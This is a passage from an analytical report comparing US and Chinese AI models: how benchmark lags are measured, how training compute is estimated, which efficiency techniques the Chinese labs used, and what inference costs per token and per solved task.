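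The questions were also less well protected from the American companies. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and ran them on servers it rented, so Z.ai and DeepSeek never received the questions. It used cloud services for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which meant sending the questions to machines it doesn't control. There is no evidence that either company trained on them. If one did, its later models would have an unfair advantage, and the Chinese lag would look longer than it is.

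CAISI runs the models itself, so mistakes in its setup can lower an open model's score. To guard against this, it used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it also reproduced a mathematics score. These are good checks on whether a model answers questions properly, but weaker ones for PortBench, where the model has to use tools over many steps and different faults could appear.

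Small details of the test setup can change a model's score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without an instruction that Z.ai recommends for laying out answers. CAISI used the instruction, but other testers may not know about such instructions. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because the institute made no special effort to get their best performance.

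Token limits could also hurt models that write a lot. CAISI capped each PortBench attempt at a million tokens, counting tokens the model writes more heavily than tokens it reads. A model could therefore fail a task it would have solved with a higher limit. UK AISI checked for this by raising the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones. The limit probably doesn't explain the lag in cybersecurity, then, but the check doesn't cover CAISI's software tests.

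Better setups would probably shorten the measured lag somewhat. They are unlikely to remove it, since V4 Pro would have to gain 34 percentage points on PortBench to match GPT-5.5.

### Models that the labs have not released

All these comparisons use models that testers could access. Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

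The effect depends on how long each side keeps its models to itself:

lag between internal models = lag between public models + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company launched it. If the lag between public releases was eight months and a Chinese lab released its own best model two weeks after finishing it, the lag between internal models would be about nine months. The two lags would be equal if both sides waited equally long before release. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and there is no delay to measure when a lab never releases a model.

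Including an unreleased model can change the measured American lead a lot in one subject and very little in another. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the measured American lead on that test would have been 20 points instead of 36. On PortBench, which tests software engineering, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were within the margin of error of each other, so the lead would have been about the same without Mythos Preview.

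Release delays also distort the trend. If American companies hold back their best models for safety reasons while Chinese labs keep releasing theirs, the gap between public models narrows even if Chinese research hasn't sped up. The gap widens when an American company releases several months of progress at once.

A business choosing a model only needs to know the gap between released models, because those are the only ones it can buy. A government concerned about cyberattacks, or about labs using their own models to speed up research, needs to know the gap between internal models. Public tests can suggest a minimum for that gap only if Chinese labs don't wait longer than American labs to release their models.

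## How much compute it took to train Chinese models

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5 about eight months after GPT-5's release. If DeepSeek used much less compute than OpenAI, its training may have been more efficient, but some of the saving would have come from starting later. Chinese labs usually publish enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute, but American labs mostly don't, so comparisons between the two countries rely on a few uncertain figures.

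### Estimating training compute

Training takes three times as many operations per token as running a model, or about six per active parameter. The total for a model is therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Researchers call these operations FLOP. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, the model on which the company built R1. It has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, so the total is

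6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or 3.3 trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI arrives at almost the same number, 3.4 × 10²⁴. The table applies the rule to later models, using figures from Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
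| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K3 is larger than V4 Pro. Moonshot AI reports that it has 104 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens of pretraining took about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as V4 Pro, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice V4 Pro's. That would still be far less than some American models used. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

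Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be badly wrong when a developer hasn't published the inputs. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* put K3's active parameters at 50 billion, and *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* assumed 65 billion. Either number would have led to a large underestimate of the compute used to train K3. Moonshot later published the actual number, but developers of closed models rarely publish theirs.

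The rule also leaves out post-training. This hardly mattered for V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. It matters more now that labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 40 percent more than the table shows for K2. The figures for the newest models are therefore probably too low, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

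### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most famous number in this debate is the cost of training V3. DeepSeek used H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

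On the company's 2,048 chips, pretraining took just under two months. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek itself pointed out that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out:

- salaries and the cost of collecting data;
- the full cost of owning the chips, which DeepSeek needed for more than these two months;
- presumably, the training of an R1-type model whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training;
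- the further training that turned V3 into R1.

Trial runs may be the largest omission. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' estimated spending on the final training of released models with their total spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
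| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

If V3's final run was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, the compute to develop V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is still cheap by American standards, but the $5.6 million for the final run isn't comparable to an American company's whole research budget.

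### How Chinese labs reduced the cost

Some methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. Others get more operations out of each chip-hour, which lowers the cost of training but doesn't change the total FLOP.

**Mixture of experts** reduces the number of operations. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about an eighteenth. It is not as good as a model that uses all 671 billion, so the real saving is less than eighteenfold. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* estimates that K3's version of the design is equivalent to having about six times as much compute.

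The design works well only if the experts share the work evenly. Developers spread them over many chips, and codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains that the busiest chip sets the pace for all of them. Experts that receive few tokens also learn little. DeepSeek's solution in V3 has three steps:

1. The routing component scores every expert for each token, and the highest scores win.
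2. The training software counts how many tokens each expert received.
3. It slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones before the next step.

These small fixed adjustments would overshoot or take too long with K3's 896 experts, so Moonshot calculates each expert's adjustment directly from the latest scores.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many as V3 took, and that Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses. If the two models learned from similar amounts of text, the smaller number of active parameters accounts for nearly the whole difference in training time. DeepSeek's other savings would then have done little more than make up for the slower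 connections between its H800 chips.

**Low-precision arithmetic** gets more operations out of each chip. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory, and by Denain and Wu's figures an H800 can process about 1.5 times as many of them per second. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek used 8 bits for much of V3's arithmetic and higher precision for the more sensitive steps. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works for an extremely large model.

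In V4's post-training, DeepSeek reduced the experts' parameters to 4 bits each. This saves memory but doesn't speed up the calculation on current chips, which multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do the calculation a third more efficiently.

**Better use of the chips' time** means keeping them from waiting for data. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips constantly send one another data about tokens whose experts are on other chips. Denain and Wu note that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections, so waiting is a bigger problem for Chinese labs. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while the network carries another.

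Published figures suggest that DeepSeek kept its chips reasonably busy during V3's pretraining, but not exceptionally so. Dividing V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the total chip time spent on pretraining gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 23 percent of the peak speed that Denain and Wu give for 8-bit arithmetic, and they assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining in general.

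Labs also waste time when training becomes unstable. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier version of V3 and repeat work, but V4's training was notably unstable. DeepSeek's remedy slowed training by about 20 percent while in use, so the software switched it on only after the model's error suddenly jumped.

**Better learning from each token** further reduces the number of operations. Moonshot trained K2 with a variant of Muon, a method for deciding how far to adjust each parameter, because it helps a model learn more from the same text. DeepSeek and Z.ai use Muon too. K3 uses a newer design, Attention Residuals, which lets later layers draw directly on the results of earlier ones. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, this design matched a standard one with 20 percent less training compute.

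A smaller model saves less training compute if the developer trains it on more text. Before post-training, V4 Flash beat the older V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's own tests despite having about a third as many active parameters. But DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as much text as V3, so its training compute was only about a quarter lower than V3's.

### American models of equal capability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI, whose data run to December 2025, marks the figures for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as unknown. It lists an estimate for GPT-5 but labels it speculative.

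Only a few pairs of models can be compared fairly. Two of the pairs below have nearly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third pair is GPT-5 and V4 Pro, which CAISI found about equally capable. The compute figure for V4 Pro comes from the six-operations rule, and the other compute figures come from Epoch AI.

| American model | Compute (FLOP) | Chinese model | Compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
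|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek R1, updated (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 |

The American developers used more compute in all three pairs, but the ratio varies a lot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, took only slightly more compute than R1.

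Differences within each country are just as large. Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, ten times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored about three points lower. Some of the score difference may come from reasoning, since the version of Claude compared could think at length before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking for almost the same score. Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as R1, but that gap reflects xAI's approach more than that of US developers in general.

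### The effect of arriving later

Training methods improve every year, so a company that reaches a given level later needs less compute, wherever it is based. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the best score of a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP rose from 139.3 to 145.1 between January and November 2025. Compute barely changed, so the gain came from better methods, better data or copying.

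Z.ai's GLM-5 is a good example of how a follower saves compute. DeepSeek had developed a form of attention that uses less compute and trained V3.2 on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt the model to it. Z.ai adopted the same design and needed only about 20 billion tokens to match the performance of its original model.

If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a company that arrives *m* months later needs less compute by a factor of

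*g*^(*m*/12)

The most recent estimate of the yearly rate comes from Moonshot, which says K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier. At that rate, an eight-month delay reduces the compute needed by a factor of

2.5^(8/12) ≈ 1.8

This means a lab no more skilled than OpenAI could have matched GPT-5 eight months later with a little over half the compute. DeepSeek appears to have matched it with about a seventh of the compute. Dividing this 6.8-fold difference by the 1.8-fold saving expected after eight months leaves a factor of about 3.7 to be explained by other causes.

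The 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own description of its progress, and the true rate for the industry may be quite different. If the industry's rate were faster, DeepSeek's skill would explain less.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Saving from arriving eight months later | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 5-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 1.5-fold |

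Methods would have to improve about 18-fold a year for the delay to explain the whole difference. Timing explains even less of the difference for the other two pairs. The updated R1 came out only three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at Moonshot's rate a factor of about 6.5 remains. The original R1 came out more than six months before gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had the benefit of later methods and still used more compute, which leaves a factor of about 2 in DeepSeek's favor.

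Distillation and errors in the estimates could each account for part of the remaining factor of roughly 2 to 6.5, so it does not measure skill alone. If post-training added 40 percent to V4 Pro's compute, as it may have for K2 Thinking, V4 Pro's factor would fall from 3.7 to 2.6. A mistake in the speculative figure for GPT-5 could raise or lower that factor further.

Not all companies try to minimize training compute. A developer that expects heavy use may use extra compute to train a small model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run. This makes its training look inefficient even if the decision was a good one.

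The calculation may also be unfair to Chinese labs, because they invented some of the methods that improved between 2025 and 2026, including much of what made K3 more efficient than K2. Subtracting the yearly improvement therefore removes some of the gains from their own skill along with the gains from waiting.

### Small teams and cheap experiments

After K3's release, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote that Moonshot's small, talented team and strong research help make up for a lot of the "compute deficit", The Decoder reported. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind similarly argued that "a small lab with taste" can reduce the compute needed to build a frontier model, even if it can't afford to serve the model to users.

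In *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, Alberto explains this by arguing that moderate constraints make people more creative, whereas a team with too few loses focus and one with too many stalls. On this view, the richest American labs have little reason to save compute, and xAI, with its huge data centers, is the clearest example. The amount of compute used to train Grok 3 fits this view, but one company's example is not much evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

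Lambert visited Moonshot and was also impressed by its team. He wrote in Interconnects that the Moonshot researchers were shocked when he joked that an OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class chips to work with. But he said the compute deficit may matter less than it seems, partly because Chinese labs until recently had fewer users to serve and could devote more of their compute to training. He also said that outsiders have very little information about how the labs divide their compute between training and serving users.

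Denain and Wu reasoned that if followers also save on experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for OpenAI, but Z.ai's was 12.3 percent, close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12 percent. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they aren't enough to show whether Chinese labs avoid much of the experimentation.

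K3's success also came partly from more compute. It has about 3.3 times as many active parameters as K2, so if Moonshot trained it on at least as much text, training compute grew at least 3.3-fold, while efficiency grew 2.5-fold. On those figures, the extra compute contributed more than the efficiency gains, though Moonshot's talented team still contributed a great deal.

### What less compute cost in capability

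DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

DeepSeek's reports are less direct about how the compute shortage affected its models. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimates from reasoning tests that V4 Pro is about three to six months behind the best closed models, but it doesn't attribute the gap to having less compute. The report's conclusion lists plans for simpler designs, more stable training and better data, and doesn't mention larger training runs.

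DeepSeek's two V4 models give a better idea of how much extra compute helps. V4 Pro took almost four times as much training compute as V4 Flash and has more than five times as many total parameters. Before post-training, Pro scored 90.1 and Flash 88.7 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The gap was much wider on SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of specific facts, with Pro scoring 55.2 and Flash 30.1.

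After post-training, Flash could match Pro on many reasoning tests if it reasoned for longer. It still had less factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size, and did worse on the hardest agent tasks. A lab with little compute can therefore build a model that reasons well, but the lab has more trouble giving it broad knowledge and the ability to finish long, hard tasks.

Moonshot drew a similar lesson for the whole field. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that open-weight developers had improved post-training quickly while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. It expected the gap with the best closed models to widen unless pretraining grew too, so it made K3 much larger. This suggests that even one of China's most efficient labs doesn't think efficiency can replace compute.

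## What the models cost to run

Making K3 larger also made it more expensive to use. K3 needs about 208 billion operations per output token, compared with 64 billion for K2. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for its predecessor, K2.6.

Providers charge customers a price per token. A provider's own cost is what it spends on chips and power to process that token, and the difference is its margin. For a customer with a job to finish, the cost per solved task matters most. Chinese models' price advantage is smaller per solved task than per token, and for some models it disappears.

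### From chip-hours to tokens

The provider's cost follows from the hourly price of a chip and the number of tokens the chip gets through in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives measured values for a recent Nvidia chip. With each user receiving 50 tokens per second, one chip processes 1,599 tokens per second for all its users together. At $1.73 an hour, the rate SemiAnalysis uses for the largest cloud companies, the cost is

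$1.73 ÷ (1,599 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 ≈ $0.30

A company that rents the same chip at the retail rate of $2.60 an hour pays $0.45. Both figures count both input and output tokens, and the test requests had 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Work with a higher share of output would cost more per token, because a chip can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one at a time.

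The cost of running a model depends heavily on how fast each user gets an answer. With one serving program, raising each user's speed from 75 to 200 tokens per second cut the chip's total output from 2,742 to 208 tokens per second and raised the cost from $0.18 to $2.31 per million tokens. A provider can therefore charge less by answering more slowly.

### Large batches

Speed costs so much because of the way chips handle memory. To compute a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to its arithmetic units, which often takes longer than the arithmetic itself. Once the parameters are there, the chip can use them to compute tokens for many users at once. Serving more users together, in a larger batch, lowers the cost per token but makes everyone wait a little longer.

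SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows the effect on a system of linked Nvidia chips. With about 198 simultaneous users, V4 Pro cost $0.017 per million tokens, and with about 6 it cost $0.11. (Both figures are far below $0.30 because they come from agent work, in which most of the input is probably text the system has already processed.)

A mixture of experts needs especially large batches. K3 uses one in 56 of its experts for each token, so a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert one token on average. Giving each expert 100 tokens every time the chip loads it takes a batch of 5,600. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on systems of at least 64 linked chips. The design is therefore cheapest for a provider with heavy traffic, and a company that downloads K3 for a few dozen employees will pay much more per token than Moonshot does.

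### A smaller memory of earlier tokens

Memory limits how large batches can grow, because each user's conversation also needs space for its stored intermediate results, called the key-value cache. For every token, each attention layer adds a "key", which describes the information the token can provide to later ones, and a "value", which holds that information, as codepointer explains. To write the next token, the model searches all the earlier keys and combines the values of those that match best. The cache and the work of searching it both grow with every token.

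DeepSeek's V4 models reduce both. In many of their layers, attention works as follows:

1. The model compresses the keys and values of several neighboring tokens into a single entry.
2. A small, cheap component scores every compressed entry for its relevance to the current token.
3. The model runs its full attention calculation only on the highest-scoring entries, along with the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

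Other layers compress far more heavily and then read every entry. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needed, even though V4 Pro uses more parameters per token. For the smaller V4 Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 percent. DeepSeek says the V4 cache is about 2 percent of the size a common older design would need.

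V4.1 Flash goes further by letting several layers share the same cache entries and storing them in 4 bits. DeepSeek reports that its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. Generating a token after a million tokens of text takes a quarter more computation than generating one after 4,000.

Moonshot's K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size table that the model updates as it reads. Old information fades from the table, so the other 24 layers keep an ordinary cache from which the model can retrieve exact details. By codepointer's calculation, the cache grows by 27 kibibytes (units of 1,024 bytes) per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers had one. A million tokens therefore take about 28 gigabytes instead of 107. According to a summary of K3's specifications, Moonshot says the method makes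 writing up to 6.3 times faster at that length.

These savings apply mainly to long texts. K3's fixed tables take up about 222 mebibytes per conversation from the first token, so below roughly 2,900 tokens the model uses more memory than it would with ordinary caches throughout. Both companies' designs save little when someone asks a chatbot short questions, but they save a lot for coding agents, which may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

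### Fewer parameters and fewer bits

The number of active parameters affects the cost of every request, long or short. V4.1 Flash uses half as many active parameters to read a token as to write one, because an input token passes through only the lower 20 of the model's 40 layers. The model computes the upper layers' main cache entries directly from the output of layer 20. DeepSeek says this nearly halves the computation needed for reading, which matters because agents read far more than they write.

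SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares the cost of running models on agent work at 50 tokens per second per user. On one AMD chip, V4.1 Flash cost $0.006 per million tokens, V4 Pro $0.018 and K3 $0.063. K3 cost three and a half times as much as V4 Pro, though it has only about twice as many active parameters. Cost also depends on the chip and the software, since K3's cost on other systems ranged from $0.038 to $0.114.

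Storing each parameter in fewer bits lets a chip load the model faster. Moonshot trained K3 to use 4-bit parameters in its experts, which hold most of the model, and 8 bits for the numbers passing through them. At 4 bits, 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. K3 is somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes because Moonshot kept the attention layers and a few other parts at higher precision. Moonshot applied the rounding during post-training, so the model could learn to compensate for it, which isn't possible when a host rounds the parameters of a finished model.

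Better software can run the same model faster on the same chips. For V4, DeepSeek wrote a program that, like DualPipe in V3's training, lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, it made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that lacked it. DeepSeek also developed a version of speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds open serving software, trained a small model of this kind for K3 and raised single-user speed from about 113 tokens per second to about 423.

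These savings show that Chinese models became cheaper to run than their predecessors, but not that they are cheaper to run than American models, because nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows what those companies' models cost to serve.

### From price per token to cost per solved task

Suppose a customer can tell whether an answer is right and keeps trying until the model succeeds. The average cost is then

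cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model with higher prices per token can cost less to run if it uses fewer tokens. V4.1 Flash's list prices are two to four times as high as those of the July version of V4 Flash, but Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that V4.1 Flash cost less per test on most agent benchmarks because it needed far fewer tokens. K3 used 132 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, about a fifth fewer than K2.6, but that reduction was far too small to offset its higher price. The output would have cost $1,980 at K3's rate, compared with $664 for K2.6.

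The price of cached input can matter more than either of the prices that companies advertise. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the provider can reuse the keys and values it has already stored. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.30 for cached input, and says that more than 90 percent of input in coding work is cached. At exactly 90 percent, the average price is

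0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57

DeepSeek's discount for cached input was about 98 percent in July, compared with 90 percent at most companies, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). DeepSeek's small cache probably helps it offer the larger discount.

Failures raise the cost through the last term of the formula. CAISI estimates that on tasks V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 58 percent of the time, so V4 Pro needs almost six times as many attempts. It would still be cheaper if each attempt cost less than a sixth as much. But a person often has to check the answers, which adds to the cost of each attempt. Suppose one attempt costs $0.28 with the cheap model and $12.50 with the expensive one, and each check costs $5. At those success rates, a solved task costs about $53 with the cheap model and $30 with the expensive one. Cheap models are therefore most attractive for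 tasks that they nearly always solve or that software can check.

### Comparisons at similar capability

In May, CAISI compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. That model had an ability score of 749, compared with 800 for V4 Pro. CAISI then compared what the two models cost on tasks that both had solved.

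V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The list prices were mixed as well:

| Price per million tokens, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

This was an improvement for DeepSeek over September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. The change is more credible because the agency reporting it has no interest in favoring DeepSeek, though CAISI used different benchmarks the second time and left PortBench out of the cost comparison.

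CAISI's result soon went out of date. DeepSeek made a temporary 75 percent discount on V4 Pro permanent at the end of May, according to its pricing page as quoted in CodeGrit's *A discount that stayed*. If all of V4 Pro's token prices fell by 75 percent from the April list, the model would be 65 to 88 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's comparison.

UK AISI calculated the cost of its cybersecurity tests using the developers' own prices, after the discount had become permanent. Its figures for cost per solved task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

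| Comparison | Older Claude model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a simulated network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Attack on a simulated network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Solved short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Solved short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as Claude, while V4 Pro cost about a seventieth as much for a network attack and a forty-fifth as much for a short task. The network figures compare the cost of equal numbers of tokens, but V4 Pro got less far with them than Opus 4.5 did, so the short tasks are a fairer comparison of value. UK AISI chose Anthropic's older flagship models for their cyber ability, though, so even for the short tasks there may have been a cheaper American way to do the same work.

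Artificial Analysis tests a much wider range of models. It calculates cost per task by dividing the cost of running its whole index by the number of tasks, including those the model fails (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The figures below are for July 17, the day after K3's launch, and come partly from another Artificial Analysis post (2026).

| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
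| Claude Fable 5 | US | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost much less than the Claude models but nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly higher. Two American models matched GLM-5.2's score at a lower cost, and Grok 4.5 scored higher than GLM-5.2 for a cent less. DeepSeek's model was by far the cheapest and had the lowest score in the table.

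Two weeks later, DeepSeek released an improved V4 Flash that scored 50. OpenAI had just cut the price of Luna by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, OpenAI credited gains in efficiency, including serving code that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized. V4 Flash still cost about 60 percent less per task than Luna. In August, The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* put V4 Flash's cost at about 3 cents per task.

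DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, fared worse. By the time DeepSeek updated it on August 13, Luna was nearly as capable and cost less per task, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, from the same newsletter. A big cut in the American model's price was enough to remove the cost advantage of one of China's cheapest strong models.

In the autumn, K3 cost $1.15 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26 at their lowest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* put K3.1 Pro at $3.68 per task. That figure isn't comparable with K3's $0.94 in July, because Artificial Analysis had since made its index harder. But it is still consistent with the November finding that the models no rival beat on both score and cost were all American.

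Chinese models as a group are therefore not consistently cheaper for a given level of ability. The evidence for a consistent price advantage is strongest for DeepSeek's small models, which have at times been much cheaper than others of similar ability.

### What other companies charge to run DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek's prices could be low because its models are cheap to run, or because something about DeepSeek or China lets it charge less. Open weights make it possible to find out, since other companies run exactly the same model on their own chips. Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, an anonymous price tracker, compared 15 hosts in June. For 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month, without any cached input, some of them charged:

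| Host | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $91 |
| Baidu (China) | $160 |
| DeepInfra (US) | $273 |
| DigitalOcean (US) | $311 |
| Alibaba (China) | $338 |
| Together (US) | $447 |

DeepSeek charged a third as much as the cheapest American host of the same model, so the model's design can't have been the whole reason for its price. Cheap Chinese electricity and general subsidies don't explain the difference well either, since Alibaba could benefit from both yet charged more than DeepInfra. The difference more likely comes from DeepSeek itself. It may have accepted a thinner margin, or it may have served the model more efficiently because it had designed the model and had more traffic to fill its batches.

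By November, most of the difference had disappeared because DeepSeek had raised its prices. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price that assumes seven cached and two uncached input tokens for every output token.

| Host | Blended price per million tokens, August | November |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $0.18 | $0.69 at peak hours |
| DeepInfra | $0.59 | $0.59 |
| Baseten (US) | $0.80 | $0.75 |

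The August prices come from Artificial Analysis and are for the April version of V4 Pro. The November prices are for the August version and come from a table by DeepInfra, which has an interest in the comparison but took the numbers from Artificial Analysis. DeepInfra acknowledges that DeepSeek is still the cheapest host during off-peak hours.

The cost of a finished task follows a similar pattern. Around the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put it at $1.77 on DeepSeek's own service and $1.85 at Nebius, a Dutch company. DigitalOcean cost $2.20 and took 13 minutes per task, compared with 19 for DeepSeek. DeepInfra cost $2.98 despite its low price per token, probably in part because it charges $0.10 per million cached tokens, more than twice DeepSeek's peak rate of $0.044. Baseten was the most expensive at $4.95.

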